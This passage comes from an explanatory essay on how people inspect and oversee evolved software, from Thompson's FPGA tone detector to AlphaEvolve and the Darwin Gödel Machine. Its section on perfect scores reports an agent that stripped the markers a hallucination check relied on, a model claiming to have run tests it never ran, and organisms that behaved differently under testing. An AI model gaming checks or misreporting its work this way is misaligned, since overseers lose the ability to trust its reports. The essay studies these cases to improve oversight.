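The genome was the same in every row, so nobody could have predicted these differences from the genome alone. Temperature mattered because the circuit could measure time only through the physical properties of its components, which change with heat. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. The damage from the move was limited. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

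### What Thompson and Layzell worked out

Thompson and Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit in much more detail. They began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates and drawing a logic diagram, although they knew this was only partly valid. The diagram contains several feedback loops, in which a cell's output eventually affects its own input. In two of the circuit's three parts, a high input breaks all of these loops because it fixes the output of some gates, whatever their other input is. Both parts should therefore stop changing within 20 nanoseconds.

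The third part's output changes only when the input drops from high to low. Tests with single pulses showed that the circuit responds to how long the input has been high, which is 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the 1 kHz tone and 50 for the 10 kHz tone. The circuit gives the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. But if nothing in the circuit changes during the pulse, it is hard to see how it can measure the pulse's length.

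Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways. They measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages change, and found that it fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to the outside one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they were able to observe every feedback loop while the circuit worked. Finally, they built a detector for pulses too brief to see on their instruments. They found no activity with any of these methods.

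The circuit's ancestors were more informative. The first ancestor to respond to frequency produced an oscillating output after each pulse, at one of two speeds depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, even though the two had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details that should not matter, such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell ignored.

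The final circuit starts in a similar way. When a pulse ends, the first part begins to oscillate, and the early oscillations depend on how long the pulse was. The other two parts convert this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this conversion well enough to reproduce it in a simulation. The conversion depends on exact delays between the parts, and the unconnected cells all lie on or next to the paths of the signals between them. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells, so the cells probably fine-tune the delays.

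Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the first part of the circuit retains the length of the pulse. The whole circuit failed both in simulation and when rebuilt from separate small chips, so the cause must be some property of the original chip that both versions lacked. They ruled out several candidates, including heating of the chip by its own activity. Their best guess was that some part of the chip slowly gains or loses electric charge during the pulse.

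Thompson and Layzell worked out what the circuit measures, when it decides, how it produces a steady output and roughly what the unconnected cells do. They could not explain one step, but they could say where in the circuit it occurs. Popular accounts tend to present the circuit as a complete mystery. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), for example, says that no human can fully understand it, which is literally true but leaves out how much Thompson and Layzell explained.

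They could also make a useful prediction without it. An evolved circuit might pass every short test and then start to misbehave after hours of normal operation. This one is very unlikely to, because every high pulse returns its logic to the same fixed state. An engineer might therefore reasonably use it, perhaps inside a simpler, verified circuit that resets it after a failure.

### Repeating the experiment on newer chips

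Thompson's work was difficult to repeat for many years because the manufacturer discontinued his chip and makers of later FPGAs kept the meaning of the configuration bits secret. Hackaday's *yo dawg i heard you like fpgas* (2019) reports that students at Cornell University worked around this by configuring a modern chip to imitate the old one. This imitation can reproduce the old chip's logic but not its physics, so a circuit evolved on it would have to depend on the newer chip's properties.

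Outsiders have since worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used it to test how much individual chips differ. They loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of nearly 6 per cent. In an ordinary digital design, the clock would hide differences like these.

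They then evolved an oscillator that had to produce a set number of pulses per second, again without a clock. The circuit produced no measurable output on two other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on a third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency greatly until the output stopped, and after refrigeration the circuit did not work until it had warmed up for several minutes. This is a much stronger dependence on the chip and its temperature than Thompson reported. However, it was a single circuit, and its frequency drifted by up to 100 pulses per second even under normal conditions.

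Whitley and colleagues had not yet recreated the tone detector, but *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports one on the same model of chip. Its method also reconfigures the chip over 130 times as fast as earlier approaches. This speed makes it more practical to evolve many such circuits and find out whether Thompson's was typical.

### Bugs in the virtual world

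Digital organisms don't have this hardware problem, because they run on ordinary digital computers, which are designed so that small differences between chips don't matter. But people programmed Avida's virtual CPU, and its behaviour, including any mistakes in it, is a law of nature for the organisms.

Adami told O'Neill that early versions of Avida contained mistakes. The team would leave the system running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning. Evolution had taken a strange path, he said, "because some bug dictated it". He said researchers need to know their system perfectly, at least at the beginning, and that getting there was the hard part of the next five years. He gave no examples, so it is unclear how much the bugs changed. But even someone with complete records of those runs could have misinterpreted them by assuming that the virtual world worked as intended.

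Even without a bug, a small detail of the virtual world can have large effects. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Avida populations that fell into two groups, one with genomes of about 50 instructions and the other with genomes about twice as long. The experimenters investigated the split only after reviewers of their paper pointed it out.

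The cause was the loop that copies the genome. It normally copies one instruction and then checks whether that was the last one. In some organisms a mutation had added a second copy instruction, so the loop checked only after every two. Suppose such a genome has an odd number of instructions, say 51. The 26th pass copies the last instruction and then, because the genome is circular, the first one again. The check comes after the first instruction, not the last, so the loop continues. The 51st pass ends on the last instruction, so the loop stops, and the offspring has exactly two copies of the genome. Someone who reads the mutated loop can work this out only if they also know that the virtual machine treats the genome as a circle.

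### A collection of surprises

This case comes from a collection of stories that researchers had mostly told each other in conversation. Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for accounts and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 and made their submitters co-authors. Many of the accounts concern errors in simulators or in how experimenters scored results.

In one of them, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cubes. Some robots evolved to have only a few cubes, which made the steps so large that the bottom of the robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the robots upwards, which gave them free energy, and they vibrated quickly across the ground. The experimenters solved the problem by changing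 the simulator and setting a minimum size.

Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a ship. Almost at once he got controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces too large for the computer to store as a number, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator calculated that the aircraft had experienced no stress. Someone who read only the controller would see a command to brake extremely hard and could not tell why it scored so well.

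Scoring can go wrong even when the simulation is sound. Researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. In some of the other accounts, organisms evolved to behave differently when experimenters were testing them.

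The collection shows that such things happen in many kinds of experiment, but not how often. The organisers asked for surprises and published a selection of them, and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. The collection also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the true frequency could be higher or lower than the stories suggest. Lehman and colleagues propose a survey of researchers, but note that this too would depend on what people choose to report. They think the most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to reward and what they did reward. Their long experience makes this plausible, but they did not measure it.

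First-hand accounts are at least less likely to be exaggerated. The collection also describes Thompson's circuit, but Thompson is not among its authors. In its account, the circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory, whereas Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over a ten-degree range.

A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), contains 26 more accounts, 16 of them newly documented. Most concern systems that learn by trial and error or from data instead of evolving. In one, programs learning to fight battles in the game *StarCraft II* let their enemies' shields recover to earn points by damaging the shields again. After the researchers fixed this, the programs found a way to break the simulator. The problem therefore also occurs in systems that don't evolve, although this collection is just as selective as the first.

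### Where to draw the boundary

A full analysis has to include anything that would alter the behaviour being studied if it changed. For Thompson's circuit, that means the unconnected cells, the temperature and the individual chip. It can also include things outside the equipment. Dharna and colleagues mention a circuit that Jon Bird and Layzell evolved as an oscillator, but which turned out to be a radio receiver. Its output depended on outside signals, so inspecting the circuit alone could not have explained it.

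In software, the boundary has to include at least the program that runs the evolved code and the one that scores it. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules that looked too short to perform its task, yet gave the right answer in every possible case. The rules relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, so someone who had only the list of rules would have concluded that they must fail.

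Researchers can't list every such dependence in advance, but they can look for some by changing the hardware or simulator instead of the organism. They can move a circuit to another chip, or run a simulated robot with smaller time steps. If the behaviour changes, something outside the genome contributes to it. Cheney's vibrating robots would probably have failed such a test. Like a knockout, the test can reveal dependence only on what the researcher thinks to change.

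Experimenters can also vary the conditions during evolution, so that no system can succeed by depending on one set of them. Thompson proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature, and later built equipment to expose evolving circuits to varied conditions. He warned that this might not work, because no experiment can cover every combination of conditions. Circuits evolved this way would probably also be easier to analyse, since they could not depend on the quirks of a single chip.

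For a digital organism in Tierra or Avida, the system to inspect consists of the genome, the neighbours, the virtual CPU, the rules and settings of the virtual world, and the series of random numbers. All of these are code or data that a researcher can read. The researcher can usually leave out the physical computer, and can check this by repeating the run with the same seed on a different computer. If the two runs match exactly, the physics of neither machine affected the result. Simulations on the Cerebras chip could fail this check because they depend on the timing of its hardware.

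## Is code evolved with language models easier to inspect?

Almost all the evolved software in the earlier sections came from random changes. Since 2023, researchers have also evolved programs by having a large language model, a neural network trained to write text and code, propose each change. The resulting programs are in ordinary programming languages such as Python, with names and comments that look as if a person wrote them.

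### How the loop works

The best-known system of this kind comes from a Google laboratory, which introduced it in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The laboratory's earlier system, FunSearch, evolved single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the system, describe how it works. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and scores it. The software then repeats six steps:

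1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few other programs as "inspirations".
2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and a request for an improvement.
3. The language model replies with an edit, which consists of passages to find and the text to replace them with.
4. The software applies the edit to the parent to produce a child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
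6. The child and its scores go into the database, where it may become a parent.

The main difference from genetic programming is in the third step. Random mutation changes code without regard to its meaning, whereas the model works from the program, its score and often a description of the problem.

### What the record leaves out

A researcher can save every program, edit, prompt and score, and so reconstruct the full ancestry. The prompts matter because a child may borrow code from one of the inspirations in its prompt, and a list of parents would not show where that code came from. Tierra's gene bank had a similar gap, because it did not identify the code that parasites had moved between genomes.

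The record does not show why the model proposed an edit. The model's output often includes a reason, as in the white paper's example of a program that trains an image classifier. The stated reason is that the classifier has only three blocks of a certain type and would learn more complex features with more capacity. The edit adds three blocks, so it is easy to follow. But the same model generated both the reason and the edit, and nothing in the loop checks that the reason led to the edit. The actual cause is a computation inside a neural network far larger than those that Beer and others dissected. Random mutation is simpler in this respect, because its cause is just a random number.

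Researchers can still experiment on the model from outside. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, chose 36 points at which a run had found a new best program, and sent the prompt from each point to a model ten more times. Typically, none of the ten replies reproduced the original program, but the new programs reached about 76 per cent of its score. Researchers can also use the software to change the prompt or the model, which could show what a proposed program depends on.

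This differs from replay in Tierra, where the same seed repeats every mutation. With a language model, a researcher who didn't save a program probably can't get it back by repeating the prompt. The ten replies are more like the new populations that Ferguson and Ofria evolved from each ancestor, because they show what was likely to happen from that point.

### A rule for Google's data centres

Novikov and colleagues make their strongest claim about readability for a short rule that assigns computing jobs to machines. They write that Google chose the rule over a neural network trained by trial and error because it performed better and had advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, and according to Google DeepMind it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

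Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take up, and m the share of its free memory. The score is

-(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | -3.0 |
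| 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | -4.9 |
| 20 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | -2.2 |

The last two terms of the formula lower the score least when c and m are equal. The rule therefore avoids the second machine, where the job would use half the free processors but little of the memory. Later jobs might then use up the processors while memory was still free. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, so the rule picks the third machine.

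The claim is fair for this rule. Anyone comfortable with fractions can work out what it does and predict which machine it will choose. But reading it does not show whether it would beat Google's previous rule, or by how much. The developers found that out by running it in a simulator and then measuring its effect in the data centres. The rule is also only a few lines long, so it is weak evidence that programs of several hundred lines would be as easy to inspect.

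For other results, the white paper reports how people checked the code but says less about whether they could explain it.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| Part of a chip's arithmetic circuit | Chip designers confirmed that it still worked correctly |
| Low-level code for running a language model | Tests on random inputs, then experts confirmed that it was correct for all inputs |
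| A program that searches for ways to multiply matrices | Exact checks of the methods it found |

The circuit change was probably easy to understand, since it only removed unnecessary bits. The matrix program found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Anyone can check this method by doing the algebra, without knowing how the program found it.

### Searching for an answer or writing a general rule

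How readable the evolved code is depends partly on what the user asks for. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in "search mode", where the evolved program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. The final answer often comes from several specialised programs run one after another. Georgiev and colleagues write that people cannot easily interpret these programs but can still study the answers.

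In generalizer mode, the program has to solve a problem at every size, and the evaluator tests it on many. One of the problems concerns Kakeya sets. Take a cube of points with p points along each edge, where p is a prime number and a line that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

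p<sup>3</sup>/4 + 7p<sup>2</sup>/8 - 1/8

points. When p is 5, this is 53 of the 125 points.

Explaining such constructions took further work. Deep Think, another Google AI system, derived and proved formulas for their sizes, and in one case a third system turned the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for the third system, so the researchers checked it by hand and found that the construction was close to one already in the literature. For a related problem, AlphaEvolve produced a construction so complicated that Deep Think had difficulty analysing it. The researchers simplified the approach by hand and found a better construction.

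These explanations are good and cover infinitely many cases. But they explain the mathematical objects, not the process that led to them, and they came from specialists with unusually powerful tools. Georgiev and colleagues also report that showing AlphaEvolve only those of its earlier solutions that were for small sizes helped them get interpretable programs.

### An agent that rewrites itself

In AlphaEvolve, the evolving program is separate from the software that runs the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) partly removes this separation, because its evolving programs are coding agents that edit their own code. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and change code. The system is named after a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests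 each change instead of requiring a proof.

The software starts with one simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, it picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, so the archive leaves out failures, much as Tierra's gene bank left out mutants that died young.

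The first agent solved 20 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, and the best agent after 80 iterations solved 50 per cent. In a separate run, scores on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues print the edits that led to the best agents, and many are easy to follow. One lets the agent replace a particular piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Others make it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best result.

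The edits changed only the code around the language model, which stayed fixed. To see how much the results depended on that model, the researchers took the first agent and the best agent from the SWE-bench run and tested them with other models.

| Language model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during evolution) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

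The same code changes added 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the model, and someone who read only the agent's code could not have predicted these differences. Thompson's circuit depended on the individual chip in much the same way.

### A perfect score without the task being done

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop inventing tool results. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had passed, when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool's output.

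One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it still had the original problem. It had removed the markers that the check looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The paper does not explain how the researchers first noticed this, but the recorded ancestry let them trace the score to a particular edit, which they print. With so few modifications, there was little to read. Another agent scored lower but had made real progress on the problem.

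The responsible edit includes a correct comment that the code now uses a structured format instead of text markers, and the change looks like ordinary tidying. A reader would see the problem only if they knew that the scoring program depended on the markers. The researchers had hidden that program from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and found that such cheating was more common when the program was not hidden.

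Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their evaluators. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions. Studying the evolved code can be part of this work, since an unexpected trick may reveal what is missing from the evaluator.

### What the newer systems record

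Several systems have since extended the Darwin Gödel Machine, and some make an agent's ancestry harder to interpret. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) stores each agent's source code and test results in a family tree. But it can also use another lineage's attempt at the same task to edit an agent, so a complete history has to include that attempt as well as the parent.

Other systems let more of the process change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer along with the coding agent. The reviewer gives feedback before the full test, so explaining why one agent did better in review than another also requires knowing which version of the reviewer assessed each. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), even the procedure for making modifications can be modified. Zhang and colleagues had kept their archive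 and their method of choosing parents fixed. They warned that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues released their code and promised the full logs, including edits and prompts. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source alternative to systems like AlphaEvolve, which typically rely on closed models. The dataset from Pelleriti and colleagues is probably the most useful public record so far. It covers 121 runs of four systems and contains 10,672 different programs, with their ancestry, prompts and scores. The systems logged different things, so the researchers converted the records to a common format. They left out any run whose programs they could not retest.

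### When names and comments are wrong

Evolved code that imitates human programmers is easier to read than Tierra's machine code. A specialist can recognise standard techniques in it, and does not have to work out what a well-named variable holds. But its comments can be wrong and mislead the reader, a problem Ray did not face when he worked out the unrolled loop. If the evaluator scores only what a program does, comments do not affect the score, so selection does not directly remove wrong ones. Wrong comments may also influence later generations, because they are part of the model's input when it proposes the next edit.

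In AlphaEvolve's edits to its matrix program, one comment reads "Increase scale slightly for better exploration", but the line it describes multiplies the scale of the random starting values by 0.2. Another edit lowers the range of scales to try, so the largest scale in the range now equals the smallest in the original program. Perhaps an earlier version multiplied by an even smaller number, and the comment describes the edit that raised it to 0.2. The intermediate versions would show whether this happened, but the white paper prints only the combined result of 15 mutations.

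According to a second comment in the same program, the code encourages exploration by randomly replacing values in the current solution. The program does replace them, but only after calculating the result it compares with the target. The replacements therefore affect only two other parts of the error the program is designed to reduce, one that favours round numbers and one that discourages large ones.

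The Darwin Gödel Machine produced similar mistakes. In one version of its editing tool, a function is supposed to check that the text around an edit is intact, but it compares the first three and last three lines of the whole file before and after the edit, along with the file's length and overall similarity. It could reject a good edit to the first line and miss damage next to an edit in the middle.

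Even Google's short scheduling rule contains a misleading name. In the code, c is named "cpu_residual", which suggests the capacity left over, but c is the share the job would use. Someone who trusted the name would think a high value meant plenty of room. The error is easy to spot in a short rule but would be much harder in a long program.

These examples do not show how often such mistakes occur, and human programmers make them too. Language models might help to find them. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) tested nine models on code with its comments removed or its names obscured, and concluded that models could be useful for judging whether names and comments match the code's purpose. The models' ratings sometimes varied between repeated tests, so a person would still have to check the code itself.

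### Has anyone measured how readable it is?

Researchers have measured the size and complexity of this code more often than how well people understand it. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.7 times as many numerical constants. In programming contests, where the starting programs were already long, neither count changed much. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found that models tend to write more complex code as the prompting continues, and that the added complexity sometimes makes the program perform worse.

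The winning programs have short ancestries, typically six edits in the mathematical runs and four in the contests, compared with 344 steps in the Avida lineage that Lenski and colleagues studied. However, a single edit can change dozens of lines, and about two thirds of the edits made more than one kind of change, such as adjusting constants while also refining the method. A researcher would have to undo the parts of an edit separately to find out which part raised the score.

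Many of the edits also add little that is new. About 30 per cent of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The most common type of edit adjusted constants. When the researchers took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their constants, 13 did at least as well as the best program at the end of the run. The later edits may therefore contain few new ideas for a reader to understand, but many constants justified only by the program's score.

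More evidence exists about ordinary code from language models, which has not been evolved. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that this code was about as readable overall as human code but had different kinds of problems. *code_transformed* (2025) measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a program. All the models it tested wrote more complex Python than people did, but all except one wrote simpler C and C++. These results may not apply to code edited over many rounds to raise its score.

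No published study appears to have tested how well people understand code evolved by language models. The closest evidence comes from the user ratings of EvoMaestro and the attempts to understand bin-packing rules, but neither tested a group of readers on what they had understood. A direct test could ask programmers to make predictions about an evolved program with its original comments, with corrected comments or with none. This would show whether the comments help readers understand the program or only make them more confident.

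## What can people rely on when they oversee evolved software?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (circulated from 2011, published in 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the program isn't given applicants' race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

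"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" describes a hypothetical bank whose program for assessing mortgage applications judges applicants by race. If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, the paper says, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it does this. A decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, is much easier to inspect. An auditor might discover that the tree uses the addresses of applicants who were born in poor areas or used to live there.

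Researchers have explained Ray's parasites, the step counter with 185 instructions, Koza's spiral formula and a cellular automaton that compares the sizes of regions, so it is too pessimistic to say that evolved programs in general are nearly impossible to explain. But the essay's claim is only that an explanation "may" be nearly impossible, and a bank's auditor would have far less time than Beer, who spent years analysing a network of 14 neurons.

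The contrast with decision trees also depends on size. A tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, endpoints, and nobody can understand all of it at once. But anyone can follow the 20 answers that led to one rejection, which is probably what the rejected applicant most wants to know.

The example also shows that people can learn a lot without reading the program, since ten applications were enough to reveal the discrimination. An auditor who suspected that addresses affected the decisions could submit the same applications with the addresses swapped, much as Moreno and colleagues swapped sensor readings between processors. This would work on any program, but the auditor has to think of testing addresses, whereas someone who reads a small decision tree will see that it uses them even without suspecting it.

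### Testing every case, or proving them all

The simplest alternative to explaining a program is to test it on every possible input. The zero-one principle makes this practical for a sorting network with 16 inputs. Such testing works only if the program's output depends solely on its current input. A program with memory might produce different output depending on earlier inputs, and Thompson's circuit could produce different output at a higher temperature.

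The number of tests also grows very quickly with the size of the inputs. A routine that takes two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs. With two 64-bit numbers, a common size in modern computers, it has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to test them all.

Suppose evolution has produced a routine that performs EQU on two 64-bit numbers with five NAND operations, and an overseer wants to know whether it always agrees with a trusted routine that compares the numbers bit by bit. For routines like this, the overseer needs a proof rather than tests. NAND acts on each bit position separately, so only four combinations of input bits can occur at any position.

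| First bit | Second bit | NAND of the two bits | NAND of the inverted bits | NAND of those two results | Trusted routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns match, so the two routines agree on all 2<sup>128</sup> pairs of numbers.

This shortcut works only if no instruction lets one bit affect another. Addition does, because of carrying. For routines that use it, engineers can use a program that tries either to find an input that makes the two routines differ or to prove that none exists, which would show that they are equivalent. The program may run out of time without an answer, and Rice's theorem implies that no method can determine equivalence for every pair of programs.

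An equivalence proof can hold even if nobody understands the evolved routine. But if the trusted routine contains a mistake, the evolved one will contain it too, and the proof does not cover how long the evolved routine takes to run. The proof also requires a trusted routine to compare with, and the bank does not have one for deciding who should get a mortgage.

### Proofs about evolved code

*Re:Form* (2025) points out that AlphaEvolve scores code by running it. But some newer systems include formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof about a program. *AutoICE* (2025), for example, describes a system that uses language models and evolution to write C code that a verifier can check.

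Samplawski and Cobb (2026), in *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation*, used proof as the measure of fitness. They wanted to connect a pulse oximeter, which measures pulse and blood oxygen, to a medical network that uses a different data format. In their system, a language model writes a translator in the language of the theorem prover PVS. The translator scores 1 if PVS verifies that every valid input produces output in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. All ten runs produced a translator that passed. On average, the first success took about ten minutes and cost 18 cents.

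Ordinary testing could not have given this guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the output's format. The output must have a number in the field for oxygen saturation, but the theorem does not require that number to be the patient's reading. A translator that always reported 98 per cent would pass. So would one that received the value 127, presumably the oximeter's code for a missing reading, and reported a saturation of 127 per cent. The output must also include a patient ID and a time. The oximeter's data contain neither, so any translator that passes has to put something in those fields itself.

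The ten translators all did essentially the same thing. These examples show that the format and the proof together allow more than one valid translation, although Samplawski and Cobb suggest that they allow only one. The translators more likely agreed because language models tend to write the sensible translation anyway. The proof applies to the PVS version, which another tool then converts into C, so users have to trust that tool as well.

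Someone could strengthen the theorem by requiring the reported saturation to equal the measured one and by specifying what to do with 127. But people have to think of each requirement and write it down, just as they have to think of what to test.

### Checking each answer

Checking a program's answers is sometimes easier than checking the program itself. In *IC3-Evolve*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026) evolved a model checker, a program that decides whether a digital circuit can ever reach a forbidden state. If it answers yes, it must supply a sequence of steps that leads to that state, and a separate simulator replays those steps.

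If the answer is no, it has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the forbidden states. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and always goes up by 2, the invariant "the count is even" proves that the counter never reaches 7. Finding an invariant can be very hard, but a separate program can check one much more easily.

A language model proposed small changes to a simple model checker, and the system kept a change only if performance improved and every answer passed these checks. After 200 rounds, the researchers counted how many problems each version could solve within half an hour.

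| Version | Problems used in evolution (100) | New public problems (100) | Industrial problems (302) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 75 | 187 |
| Original with a better standard component | 85 | 85 | 198 |
| Evolved, with the same component | 92 | 94 | 225 |

One proposed change would have increased the number of solved problems by nine, and someone who looked only at the score would have adopted it. But it failed the separate checks, and the system rejected it.

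During evolution, the checks used by Miao and colleagues cover only the test problems, so they could miss a faulty change that gives wrong answers only on other circuits. Their claim that the checks prevent unsound changes from being deployed is therefore too strong. Users can catch such errors by continuing to check every answer. They then have to trust only the separate checking programs, and at worst the evolved program will take too long or fail to produce an answer that passes.

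Thompson and Layzell proposed a similar arrangement for evolved circuits. Engineers would surround the circuit with a simpler mechanism that resets it to a safe state after a failure, and they could perhaps formally verify that mechanism.

Such a wrapper is easy to write for an evolved sorting program. The wrapper checks that the output is in order and contains exactly the same numbers as the input. The second check is needed because an empty list would pass the first. If either check fails, or the program takes too long, the wrapper sorts the original list by a standard method. Users therefore always get a correctly sorted list, provided the evolved program can do nothing except return its output.

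The tone detector is harder to wrap. A wrapper could reset it if its output started to flicker, but would need its own tone detector to check whether a steady output was correct. Thompson and Layzell noted that recovery becomes more feasible as engineers understand more about how a circuit can fail, so even a partial explanation helps.

### Making programs easier to inspect

When nobody can check the answers, overseers depend more on reading the program. It can help to restrict evolution to forms that people can read, such as decision trees or the state machines that Jefferson and colleagues evolved to follow a trail. A reader can then trace how the program reaches any decision. The program may still be wrong, or its success may have no short explanation, as the 13-state ant showed. The restriction can also exclude better solutions, which is why Thompson let his circuit break the usual design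 rules.

Miao and colleagues instead restricted where evolution could make changes. They divided the model checker's code into a few named areas, such as the order in which it tackles subproblems. Most rounds allowed changes in only one area, and each change could add at most 80 lines. This tells a reviewer where to look and leaves little to read, but many small changes can still add up to a complicated program. Selecting for short programs also reduces the amount of reading, but it doesn't guarantee that the code is clear.

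Records of ancestry help when the finished code is puzzling. Miao and colleagues saved every proposed change with its test results. They describe three accepted changes to the part of the model checker that repeatedly tries to extend facts from one stage of a proof to the next. The first barely reduced the average solving time, from 1,050.6 seconds to 1,050.4 (counting each unsolved problem as an hour), but it began to record how often these attempts succeeded. The second skipped stages where attempts kept failing, and the third allocated more attempts to stages where they had worked. The average fell to 943 seconds.

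With a record like this, an overseer can find which change introduced a fault, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine's misleading perfect score. Undoing the change may not be enough, because later changes may depend on it. When Lenski and colleagues reversed one early mutation in an Avida organism, the organism could no longer perform EQU. The record is also of little use until somebody notices a fault.

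### Running the program only inside a virtual machine

Overseers can also limit what a program can do, whether or not they understand it. Ray ran his organisms only on a virtual computer. His most urgent reason was that programs evolving in a real computer's machine code might turn into something like viruses or worms, which would be hard to eradicate because they would keep changing. A program on a virtual machine is only data to the real computer, and Ray considered it no more of a threat than a text file.

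Ray's second reason was that organisms written for one kind of hardware would become obsolete with it, whereas a virtual computer can be moved to new machines. His third was that ordinary machine code is fragile, so organisms written in it might hardly evolve at all. He acknowledged that this third reason could make the first two irrelevant.

Tierra's language has no instruction for opening a file or sending a message over a network, so an organism can do neither, however it evolves, unless the virtual computer has a fault. This makes oversight much easier, because people can check the virtual computer, a single program that they wrote and that does not evolve, instead of tens of thousands of evolved genotypes.

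But the virtual machine does not make the organisms correct or easy to understand, and it offers less protection when a program has to do useful work outside it. The oximeter's translator has to send readings to the medical network, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have to run commands and change files. People overseeing such programs also have to decide which outside actions to allow and how to check the results.

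### What reviewers accept in practice

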